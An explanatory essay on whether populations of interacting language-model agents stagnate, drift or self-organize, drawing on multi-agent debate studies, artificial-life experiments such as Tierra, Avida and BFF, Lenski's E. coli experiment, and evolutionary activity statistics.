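# Do populations of interacting language-model agents stagnate or self-organize?

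## What would count as stagnation, drift or self-organization?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text it is given. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, in which the model reads a description of its situation, sends a message or takes an action, reads the result and continues. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Engineers usually build agents to finish a task. Researchers have also put them together in simulated towns and on closed social networks, often with no task, and Moltbook, a social platform populated mostly by AI agents, is a similar public setting. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the question changes in such settings, from how well a team performs within an assigned structure to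 what structure emerges from the agents' interactions.

Perhaps no population of language-model agents self-organizes. Most ways in which parts can act on each other lead to repetition or noise, and on this view adding agents and messages adds activity without adding structure. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* examines the 256 "elementary" cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell takes its next colour from its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Under about two-thirds of the rules, the pattern stayed a fixed size. Under the rest it grew forever, but more than half of these growing patterns merely repeated themselves, so only about 14% of all the rules produced anything more complicated. With three colours, about 85% of the rules that Wolfram tried still ended in quite regular behaviour, and he concluded that, past a certain point, more complicated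 rules do not produce more complex behaviour overall. This finding weakens the argument that language-model agents will organize simply because each one is so complicated.

Still, the survey is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. Wolfram gave every rule the same weight, whereas people who build agent populations choose their rules, and a few of the three-colour automata were still producing interacting structures after 3,000 steps, with no sign of stopping. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) call emergence "cheap", since Conway's Game of Life produces moving patterns from four rules and populations of language models already form conventions and communities. However, they think the agents in such populations have nothing at stake. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish between systems whose complexity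 arises from simple parts and systems whose parts have already absorbed structure from a complex environment. Language models belong to the second group. A population of them starts with far more structure than a row of cells, but some of the order that an observer finds in it may have come from the training text.

### Where change can happen

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. After that the weights usually stay fixed. For this reason, *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as largely static, meaning that what happens in one interaction does not naturally improve an agent's later behaviour. Developers have practical reasons to leave the weights fixed, since updates are expensive and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

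An agent can still change its behavior in response to earlier events without any change to its weights, provided that those events are in its context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if the window contains a record of a failed attempt, the model may avoid the same mistake. Deleting the record removes the improvement, whereas an improvement from training would remain in the weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%.

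The context window is finite, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. Long-running agents therefore periodically summarize their history, or write notes to files and read them later. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of six agents whose identity, memory and routines were stored in text files they could edit, so most of their adaptation took place in those files.

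Change can accumulate in four places in a running population: the context windows, the stored notes, the shared environment with its files and tools, and the membership, if agents come and go. Some experiments add the weights as a fifth. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), for example, the models are trained on solutions that pass a check by other models. Paolo and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerraLingua* that when the weights stay frozen, behaviour cannot grow more complex through internal adaptation alone, and that the growth must come from changes in the shared environment.

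### A notebook kept for a hundred days

Suppose twenty agents, all running the same model, share a notebook for a hundred days. Every day each agent reads some pages and adds one entry, for 2,000 entries in all. Nobody gives them a task. We can distinguish the possible outcomes for the notebook by asking three questions.

| | Does anything change? | Is there a cause other than chance? | Do the agents keep what arises and build on it? |
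|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | No longer | Does not arise | No |
| Drift | Yes | No | They may keep it, by luck |
| Selection | Yes | Yes | They keep some of it, and need not build on it |
| Self-organization | Yes, until the structure is in place | Yes | They keep the structure, and need not build on it |
| Cumulative culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended evolution | Yes, with no settled end state | Yes | Yes, continually |

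*Stagnation* means that the population has stopped producing anything new. For example, by day 30 every entry might thank the other agents for their entries and wish them a productive day. The agents might also repeat the same six topics every week, or stop writing. Counting entries would miss the first two cases, because the agents would still write as often as before. A better measure is the share of each day's entries that have no close match on earlier pages, and whether it falls to nearly zero and stays there.

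*Drift* is change that results from chance rather than from any advantage of what spreads. Suppose that the notebook starts with two entries, one that opens with the date and one that opens with the author's name, and that each later entry copies the opening of an earlier one picked at random. Neither style is better. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, every share of dated entries from almost none to almost all is equally likely after 2,000 entries. Within a single run, the share barely changes after the first few hundred entries. A notebook in which 85% of entries open with the date could therefore arise by chance, even though it might look as if the agents had a reason to prefer dates.

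Similar mathematics applies to multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief by a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. If these add up to A, and the correct answer's share of the total is p, then the agent gives the correct answer with probability p. The agent then reads n answers and, for each one, adds one to the matching number. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, about np of those answers will be correct, and the expected new share is (Ap + np)/(A + n), which equals p. The share can rise or fall in any particular debate, but on average it stays the same. A process with this property is called a martingale.

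The result depends on the symmetry between the agents. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which a single response strongly consistent with the truth is enough to raise the expected correctness of the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which makes the comparison with the urn explicit, describes another exception. If agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, belief in the correct answer tends to rise.

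That second remedy is a case of *selection*, in which some variants persist or spread more than others because of what they are or do. In the notebook, selection would be at work if dated entries were easier to find and agents therefore copied them more often. One notebook isn't enough to show this, so an observer would restart the hundred days many times and see whether dates win in nearly every run or in about half. The baseline would be a neutral model, a simulation in which only chance operates. Even if dates won consistently, the cause might just be a habit the model learned in training. The observer could test for this by having twenty agents write in separate notebooks, since agents with such a habit would date their entries even without seeing one another's.

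*Self-organization* means lasting group-level structure that no designer or central controller imposed. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, defines it more loosely, as the elements of a system "interact[ing] to produce a global function or behavior". He contrasts it with central control and with merely distributed work, where each element does its part and need not interact with the rest. In a group of twenty agents, for example, three might be maintaining an index by day 20 while the others file their entries under its headings, and everyone might leave a note before changing a page, all without being instructed to. An observer would check that the arrangement survives when new agents replace the indexers, and that it fails to appear when agents cannot read each other's pages. Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter criterion for emergence, which requires a shorter description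 of the system to remain predictive. The description "three indexers and seventeen writers" would meet it if it predicted tomorrow's entries nearly as well as twenty individual histories would.

Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, hold that any dynamical system can count as self-organizing if you observe it in the right way. So an observer of the notebook should decide which pattern matters before looking for it.

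In *cumulative culture*, members of a population pass on knowledge or practices, and later members improve them. For example, an agent writes down a procedure for checking claims on day 12, another adds a step on day 31 that catches errors the first version missed, and a newcomer turns the procedure into a small program on day 60. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, would drop the requirement of improvement and ask only that a population modify and retain what its members learn from each other. They also distinguish "tall" culture, in which each step builds on the one before, from "wide" culture, a growing stock of unrelated traditions, such as forty separate tips in the notebook.

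Accumulation is hard to tell from reinvention. Borg and colleagues discuss a theory that many ape traditions only look cumulative. On this theory, each ape works out the behaviour for itself from a repertoire that any able-bodied ape has, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right objects. Language models also have an enormous repertoire, so an agent that never saw the day 12 entry might well write the same procedure on day 60. To check, the observer should rerun the notebook from day 13 without that entry and see whether the program still appears.

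*Open-ended evolution* is the continued production of new forms that the population keeps and builds upon, with no settled end state. For example, the checking program might lead to disputes about evidence, and the agents might then create a panel to settle them. The panel's rulings could become precedents that later agents argue over. Each step would open possibilities that did not exist before. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that a workshop on the subject found several kinds of it and no simple single test. A hundred days could not establish that a population's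 evolution was open-ended. At most, the observer could say that new kinds of entry were arriving as fast at the end as in the middle, and that later ones depended on earlier ones.

### Organizing first and stagnating afterwards

A population can self-organize and then stagnate. The notebook's index is complete by day 20, and from day 40 onwards every entry fits an existing heading and repeats what is already there. The idea of an attractor, a state towards which a process tends from many starting points, gives a reason to expect this. *How can we think the complex?* describes self-organization as the movement of a system into an attractor, after which even major disturbances have little or no effect. The stability that makes a structure last also keeps new things out. Gershenson reaches the same point using Shannon's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next symbol in a sequence is.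 If low entropy means high organization, the most organized notebook possible is one whose next entry is completely predictable.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which agents organized and then reached a plateau. Fifty agents with fixed personas and self-written memories communicated as they liked on three social platforms, in ten runs of the same world from identical starting conditions. In every run, nearly all the agents were in contact in the first hours, then the average number of contacts fell to a low level and stayed there. From one hour to the next, a pair in conversation fell silent with a probability of about 0.57, and a silent pair resumed with a probability of only 0.014. The few pairs that kept talking for seven hours or more tended to continue.

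Some of the same pairs formed in several of the ten worlds, more often than chance or the sociability of the individual agents would explain. Against the stricter of these two baselines, however, this held only in the main configuration and not with the other models and sets of personas. The network had organized and levelled off with few connections, but this does not mean that the surviving pairs had run out of things to say. What they said to each other has to be measured separately.

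### Why activity, agreement and novelty can mislead

Agents may interact a great deal without improving their answers. When Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.9% of the time. Accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers, and 70.5% after five rounds, slightly worse than a single agent. The martingale does not by itself imply a decline. The decline probably occurs in part because agents who read each other's answers come to share each other's mistakes, so the final vote pools less independent information.

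Agents can also agree without having coordinated. In the experiment by Downes and colleagues, groups of four agents drew on a common stock that partly regrew each period, and every group running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with exactly 30 units in the stock, under all conditions. The stock settled at 30 because of the refill rule, not because the agents coordinated. Any group that tried to take more than was there emptied the stock, and the simulation then restored a tenth of its capacity of 300. Scripted agents with no language model also reached 30, within two to four periods. Similarly, twenty copies of one model might all date their entries in the notebook in the same format without having read any of it.

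A program that filled the notebook with random words would produce a novel entry every time. Packard and colleagues discuss a subtler case, a very simple system devised by Hintze that generates new entities indefinitely, but they are all statistically much the same. Definitions of open-ended evolution therefore tend to require "interesting" novelty, though Packard and colleagues consider "interesting" vague and subjective.

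## What happened when artificial-life researchers let programs evolve?

Since about 1990, artificial-life researchers have studied programs that compete to leave copies of themselves, which the patterns in Wolfram's cellular automata did not do. The researchers fill a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and leave them running for millions or billions of steps. These programs are far simpler than language-model agents and have learned nothing from human text, so any order among them must come from the starting program, the rules of the simulated world or evolution itself. The experiments bear on two easily confused questions, whether organization arises at all and whether new forms keep appearing afterwards.

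### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory serves as a habitat for programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) put a single hand-written program of 80 instructions into this memory, a "soup" with room for 60,000 instructions. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which gets its own simulated processor. Making each copy takes about 800 steps.

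Ray set no goal for the programs, but processor time and memory were scarce. The system runs each program briefly in turn, so a program that needs fewer steps to copy itself tends to leave more offspring. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, usually older ones and those that have caused many errors. The system also flips bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

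In ordinary machine code, almost any such change breaks the program. Ray therefore designed a less fragile language with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern, and the system searches nearby for a matching pattern.

This search made parasites possible, because Tierra lets a program run its neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone, but if an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the search finds that program's copying routine and the parasite uses it. The parasite outcompetes its host because it has only 45 instructions to copy. Parasites typically appeared within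 the first few million instructions of a run.

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later evolved that got around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the address and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. They were followed by cheaters of 27 instructions, which sat between two such neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

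Ray also tested whether parasites affected the diversity of the rest of the soup. He started a community with 20 sizes of self-sufficient program and no mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added one parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Ray described this as open-ended evolution, but his longest runs are less clear evidence of it. In runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million. After that, the dominant size kept shifting within this range, but no community settled at much larger sizes. Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew towards 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray had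 kept the mutation rate constant while the programs became about ten times longer, so they probably made too few accurate copies of themselves to survive.

Longer programs were not more complex, either. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish analysed a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions and found 26 types of program that differed in how they interacted with others. He estimated how much of each type's code mattered to its behaviour. About 70 of the ancestor's 80 instructions mattered, and no later type exceeded that number. In a program of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion steps, only about 34 did.

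In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish varied how strongly the system favoured short programs. At the best setting, a program with nearly twice the ancestor's complexity appeared within the first 50 million steps. One other program exceeded the ancestor's complexity, at 4.1 billion steps, and only simple ones appeared after it. Standish measured the complexity of individual programs, but Tierra's most striking innovations were relationships between programs. He suggested that measuring the whole ecosystem's complexity would be better, but knew of no good way to do it.

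### Avida

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, lets researchers reward programs for particular tasks. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution could produce a function too complicated to arise in one step. The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logical instruction is "nand", which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU requires at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

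Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function, and evolved for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. An organism that performed a rewarded function got more processor time. The simplest functions doubled that time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
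|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they tested more variants on average than those in the first row, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions on which EQU could build. No particular simpler function was essential, since at least one population evolved EQU under every combination in the middle row.

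The researchers also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first organism in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were each necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed it, the organism could no longer perform EQU.

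Avida shows that evolution can build on earlier results, but the researchers chose which results to reward, which arguably biased the experiment towards success. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it leaves open whether a population would produce its own intermediate steps without a list of rewards chosen by researchers.

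### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In their language, BFF, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark a loop.

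In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a strip of 128 bytes, runs the strip and cuts it back in half. Instructions and data share the strip, so a running program can overwrite both itself and its partner. There is no fitness function, and the simulation never adds or removes a program. But if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, both copies can then do the same to other programs.

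To detect when self-replicators took over, the researchers measured how much further the soup could be compressed than its byte frequencies would predict. This score is about zero for random bytes and high for a soup full of copies. In 40% of 1,000 runs, it jumped within 16,000 epochs as self-replicators took over.

The researchers then checked whether the replicators had been there from the start. If so, they should take over quickly, but only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted one hand-written replicator. When they removed random mutation, takeovers were about as frequent as before. When they also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, the share of runs with a takeover rose to about 50%. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

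Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They could identify a replicator directly by running a program against random partners over several generations, which let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. In the interacting soup, they tested 5 million programs on average before finding a replicator. When they instead drew programs of uniformly random bytes, it took 29 million, but when they drew half of the bytes from the instructions, it took only 450,000.

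This last comparison favours random search somewhat, because the researchers chose the mixture knowing which bytes were instructions. They also tried a process that mutated 1% of the bytes at a time, similar to the rate of change in the soup. It needed 440 million programs when the mutations were uniformly random, and about 4 million when they were drawn from the mixture rich in instructions. Interaction was therefore a much better search method than uniformly random mutation, but no better than mutation biased towards instructions.

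A replicator still needed interaction to spread, because a process that changes each program separately cannot fill a soup with copies. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could assemble copied pieces into larger ones. Replicators still appeared, but they did not take over. In the notebook example, a new style of entry can arise by chance, and selection explains why it then fills the notebook.

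Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise after billions of executions, although a hand-written replicator often took over when they planted one. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, much longer than the first replicators in other languages. By contrast, in a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

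Some soups also kept changing after the first takeover. On a grid of programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor, replicators that wrote to their neighbours through a storage area called the stack often formed an ecosystem of several variants. Replicators using the processor's more efficient memory-copying instructions then replaced them. The researchers present this as anecdotal evidence and leave open how much complexity could eventually arise.

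### Bacteria in a constant environment

Richard Lenski, the first author of the Avida study, also began a long-term experiment with living bacteria, which Jeffrey Barrick has led since 2022. Twelve populations of *E. coli* grow in flasks where glucose is scarce. Every day the researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they regrow. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the researchers froze them because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

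To measure fitness, the researchers grow an evolved population together with a reference strain and divide its growth rate by that of the reference. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would if it were approaching a limit. But a curve can slow down forever without having a limit. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

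- with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), which never exceeds about 1.70
- without a ceiling: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, which keeps growing, ever more slowly

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. All nine had continued to improve, by an average of 5.1% over the 20,000 generations. The curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%, and the curve without one 3.9%. This is good evidence against a nearby limit, but it does not explain the continued gains. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between rival genetic explanations.

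Fitness can also rise without any new ability, if a population only gets slightly better at what it already does. But the bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along for another purpose. Neither the ancestor nor any of the other populations could feed on it. Lenski writes on the experiment's website, The LTEE, that the bacteria proved him wrong by finding new ways to live in such simple flasks.

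The contrast with digital evolution may be smaller than it looks. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion*, evolved ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations with rewards for 77 logic functions. The curve with a ceiling fitted all ten better. They then took the most common organism from each population and continued its evolution ten times, for another 200,000 generations. In 17 of these 100 continuations, fitness passed the ceiling predicted for it. One of the original populations had hardly changed for more than 100,000 generations, yet in one of its continuations fitness soon grew more than a millionfold. (Each newly rewarded function can double fitness in Avida, so such numbers are not comparable with those for bacteria.)

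A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that evolution has finished. Still, 83 of the continuations stayed below the predicted ceiling, and a fixed list of rewards means some best possible organism exists. Wiser and colleagues accept this, but argue that that limit may be too far away to matter in practice.

### Why digital evolution levels off

In 1998, Bedau and colleagues argued that no known artificial system showed the unbounded evolutionary activity seen in the fossil record, according to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*. Standish wrote that two such systems, Tierra and Avida, produce a rich diversity at first but "ultimately peter out".

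The worlds may be too small for complexity to keep growing. Tierra's soup held about 375 copies of the ancestor and the Avida populations had 3,600 organisms, whereas each flask of *E. coli* holds hundreds of millions of cells. A larger population tries more mutations, including rare ones that make new adaptations possible. The size of the memory can also limit how long programs become. When Standish removed the disadvantage of being long, programs grew until one occupied more than half of the memory and had no room for a copy. However, complexity did not keep growing in his experiments even though his soup was twice the size of Ray's and most of his runs lasted 10 billion steps. None of these experiments varied the size of the world alone, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

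Another possibility is that the simulated physics is too simple, and evolution soon exhausts what it offers. Tierra's physical environment consists of processor time and uniform memory, and a program can become only so efficient at using them. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions, which left little to trim, and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The *E. coli* flasks are also simple and constant, which counts against this explanation, though they may be simple only by comparison with nature. The medium contained an unused food, and a bacterium's chemistry allows mutations to have far more kinds of effect than Tierra's set of 32 instructions does. Ray later tried to enrich Tierra's environment by spreading it across the internet. Standish reports that multicellular programs persisted there, but that complexity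 did not grow.

Avida provides the strongest case that fixed tasks cause stagnation, because whether EQU evolved at all depended on the choice of rewards. Once the lineage that the researchers traced could perform all nine rewarded functions, it could improve only by reproducing more efficiently. An earlier paper by Standish, *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (1999), criticizes Avida on these grounds. Avida's organisms do not interact directly, so researchers have to impose a task to prevent stagnation, while Tierra's organisms present each other with tasks. But Tierra also levelled off, so fixed tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

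Finally, the programs may have too few ways to encode something new. *Creativity in Evolution* describes the innovations in systems like Tierra as "fairly restricted", and notes that their designers thought mostly about how individuals reproduce and little about how they interact with each other and their environment. Tierra's parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters fit this description, since each gets its few dozen instructions copied by using another program's code or processor. The differences between SUBLEQ, Forth and the Z80 also show that the language strongly affects how replication starts and first improves, but they do not show that a richer language would keep innovation going.

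These explanations are compatible, and in each of them evolution stalls when no next step is both within reach and useful. The Avida experiment is the most direct evidence for this, because the complex function stopped evolving when the researchers removed the useful steps.

### Whether organization arises, and whether innovation continues

Organization can arise without a designer. Nobody designed Tierra's parasites or the defences against them, and in *Computational Life* nobody wrote even the first replicator. These results contradict the view that interacting parts almost always produce only repetition or noise. But interaction alone is not enough, since replicators did not take over in 60% of the BFF runs in the time allowed, and they never took over in the SUBLEQ soups.

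The evidence that innovation continues is much weaker. In Tierra, new relationships between programs appeared quickly, but the programs did not become steadily more complex. Programs in Avida can keep improving after a long plateau, but only towards rewards that its users chose. The bacteria kept improving over 60,000 generations even though their environment did not change.

So in populations of language-model agents, the roles or conventions of the first days are a poor guide to what will happen later, and a quiet period need not be the end of change. The explanations may also apply differently to these agents. An agent can write down almost any idea in ordinary language, so a shortage of ways to encode new forms is less likely to hold it back than a lack of anything that makes some ideas more useful to keep than others.

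## How is open-ended evolution measured, and what is it thought to require?

To tell whether evolution has levelled off, researchers need a measure that works for both simulated programs and fossils. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed one called evolutionary activity statistics. It relies on the assumption that useful innovations tend to persist, so an observer can detect them without knowing what they are useful for. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes.

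### A counter for every component

The observer first chooses what to count as a component, for example a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component *i* then gets a counter, *a*ᵢ(*t*), which rises by one in every time step in which the component exists and reads zero while it is absent. From the counters the observer calculates four quantities:

- diversity, *D*(*t*): the number of components present
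- total cumulative activity, *A*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*): the sum of all the counters
- mean activity, *M*(*t*) = *A*(*t*)/*D*(*t*)
- new activity, *N*(*t*): the sum of only those counters that lie between two thresholds, *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*(*t*)

The lower threshold excludes components that may have survived by chance, and the upper one excludes components that have been around for a long time.

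In a toy population, component X lasts for five steps, Y dies out after step 2, and Z appears in step 3. Suppose a component counts as new when its counter is exactly 3.

| Step | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
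| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

In step 5 the counters add up to 8, and two components are present, so the mean is 4. Only Z counts as new, which gives 3/2 = 1.5. Total activity does not rise between steps 2 and 3, because Y's counter drops out of the sum.

A component can also persist by luck. To estimate how much persistence comes from luck, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the real system. Whenever an individual is born in the real run, a randomly chosen individual reproduces in the shadow, and whenever one dies, a random individual dies in the shadow. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run, but no component in it has an advantage. The observer subtracts the shadow's activity from the real run's and treats only the remainder as evidence of adaptation.

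### Three classes of system

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Systems in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo under some settings |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo under other settings |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

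In John Holland's Echo model, agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters that they inherit. Echo reached class 2 at intermediate mutation rates, provided that agents interacted often and lost resources fairly quickly, but it never reached class 3. A single genotype filled the world when mutation was very rare, and useful genotypes could not spread when nearly every child was a mutant.

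Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had earlier compared the fossil record with two artificial systems in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*. The systems were Evita, whose self-copying programs resemble those of Tierra, and Bugs, whose agents live on a grid. Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but in neither artificial system, according to a summary in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026).

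The fossil record is a less secure standard than its place in class 3 suggests. Bedau and colleagues used two data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Neither has a shadow, so the researchers assume instead that a badly adapted family would have died out before leaving any fossils. They also acknowledge that more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which could exaggerate the growth in diversity.

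A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, stays above zero in the long run. A curve that rises forever but ever more slowly, such as the fitness curve for Lenski's bacteria, which has no ceiling, would count as bounded. A finite run can't settle long-term behavior, so researchers have to judge from the trend.

### Geb

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that his simulated world, Geb, was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent inherits rules for growing its neural network, which receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Channon set no fitness function, so whether a behaviour succeeds depends on what the other agents do.

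Channon's later paper, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, described the early stages of this evolution. The first dominant species always consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to fight and mate. Its members kept each other moving by exchanging signals. Then "rebels" evolved, which turned to face these agents and held their direction while attacking.

The components Channon counted were parts of the growth rules that agents actually used. In a typical run of six million steps, new activity stayed positive, and total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow. Diversity stayed bounded because the networks had a size limit. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that growing mean activity would also make total activity unbounded, though they had never seen this happen. Channon therefore added the combination of bounded diversity and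 growing mean activity to class 3.

Channon did not consider the result conclusive. Mean activity grows forever if a single component never dies out, as it would in the toy population if X survived indefinitely. He thought the test should use the median instead, but when he used it, Geb's advantage over its shadow appeared to level off. He also suspected that the shadow was a poor comparison, because after millions of steps its population has little in common with the real one and no longer shows what chance would do to it.

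His revised test copies the real population into the shadow every 1,000 steps and compares the two runs component by component. A component's normalized counter rises by one if the component survives only in the real run, falls by one if it survives only in the shadow, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose that in the toy population the shadow loses X in three of the five steps and never loses Z. Z's survival in the real run is then no evidence that Z is useful, and its normalized counter is still 0 at step 5. X's counter is 3, so total activity is 3 rather than 8.

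The same procedure gives a threshold for new activity. If a component has no effect on survival, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable, so its normalized counter is as likely to reach +10 as −10. Channon therefore finds the most negative counter in a run and treats a component as adaptive only if its counter exceeds the absolute value of that number. No counter in his runs fell as low as −30, so he used 30 as the threshold.

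Geb also passed the revised test in a typical run, with growing median activity. But three of the twenty runs effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which can support only one or two species at a time.

Subtracting the shadow's activity changed the result of a simulation that de Pinho and Sinapayen tested in 2026. Its agents eat each other and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. Total activity appeared unbounded in 8 of 20 runs before the subtraction. Afterwards it was bounded, and even falling, in all 20, and new activity was almost always zero. The researchers classified the curves by eye. They counted trait values as components and leave open whether counting species would give a different result.

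The dispute over Geb is mostly about what its success means. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World*, note that researchers disagree about whether a gene that persists must be beneficial. They also doubt that unbounded adaptation amounts to the explosion of complexity seen in nature. Channon concedes that nobody can follow what Geb's agents are doing after the early stages, because their networks become too hard to interpret.

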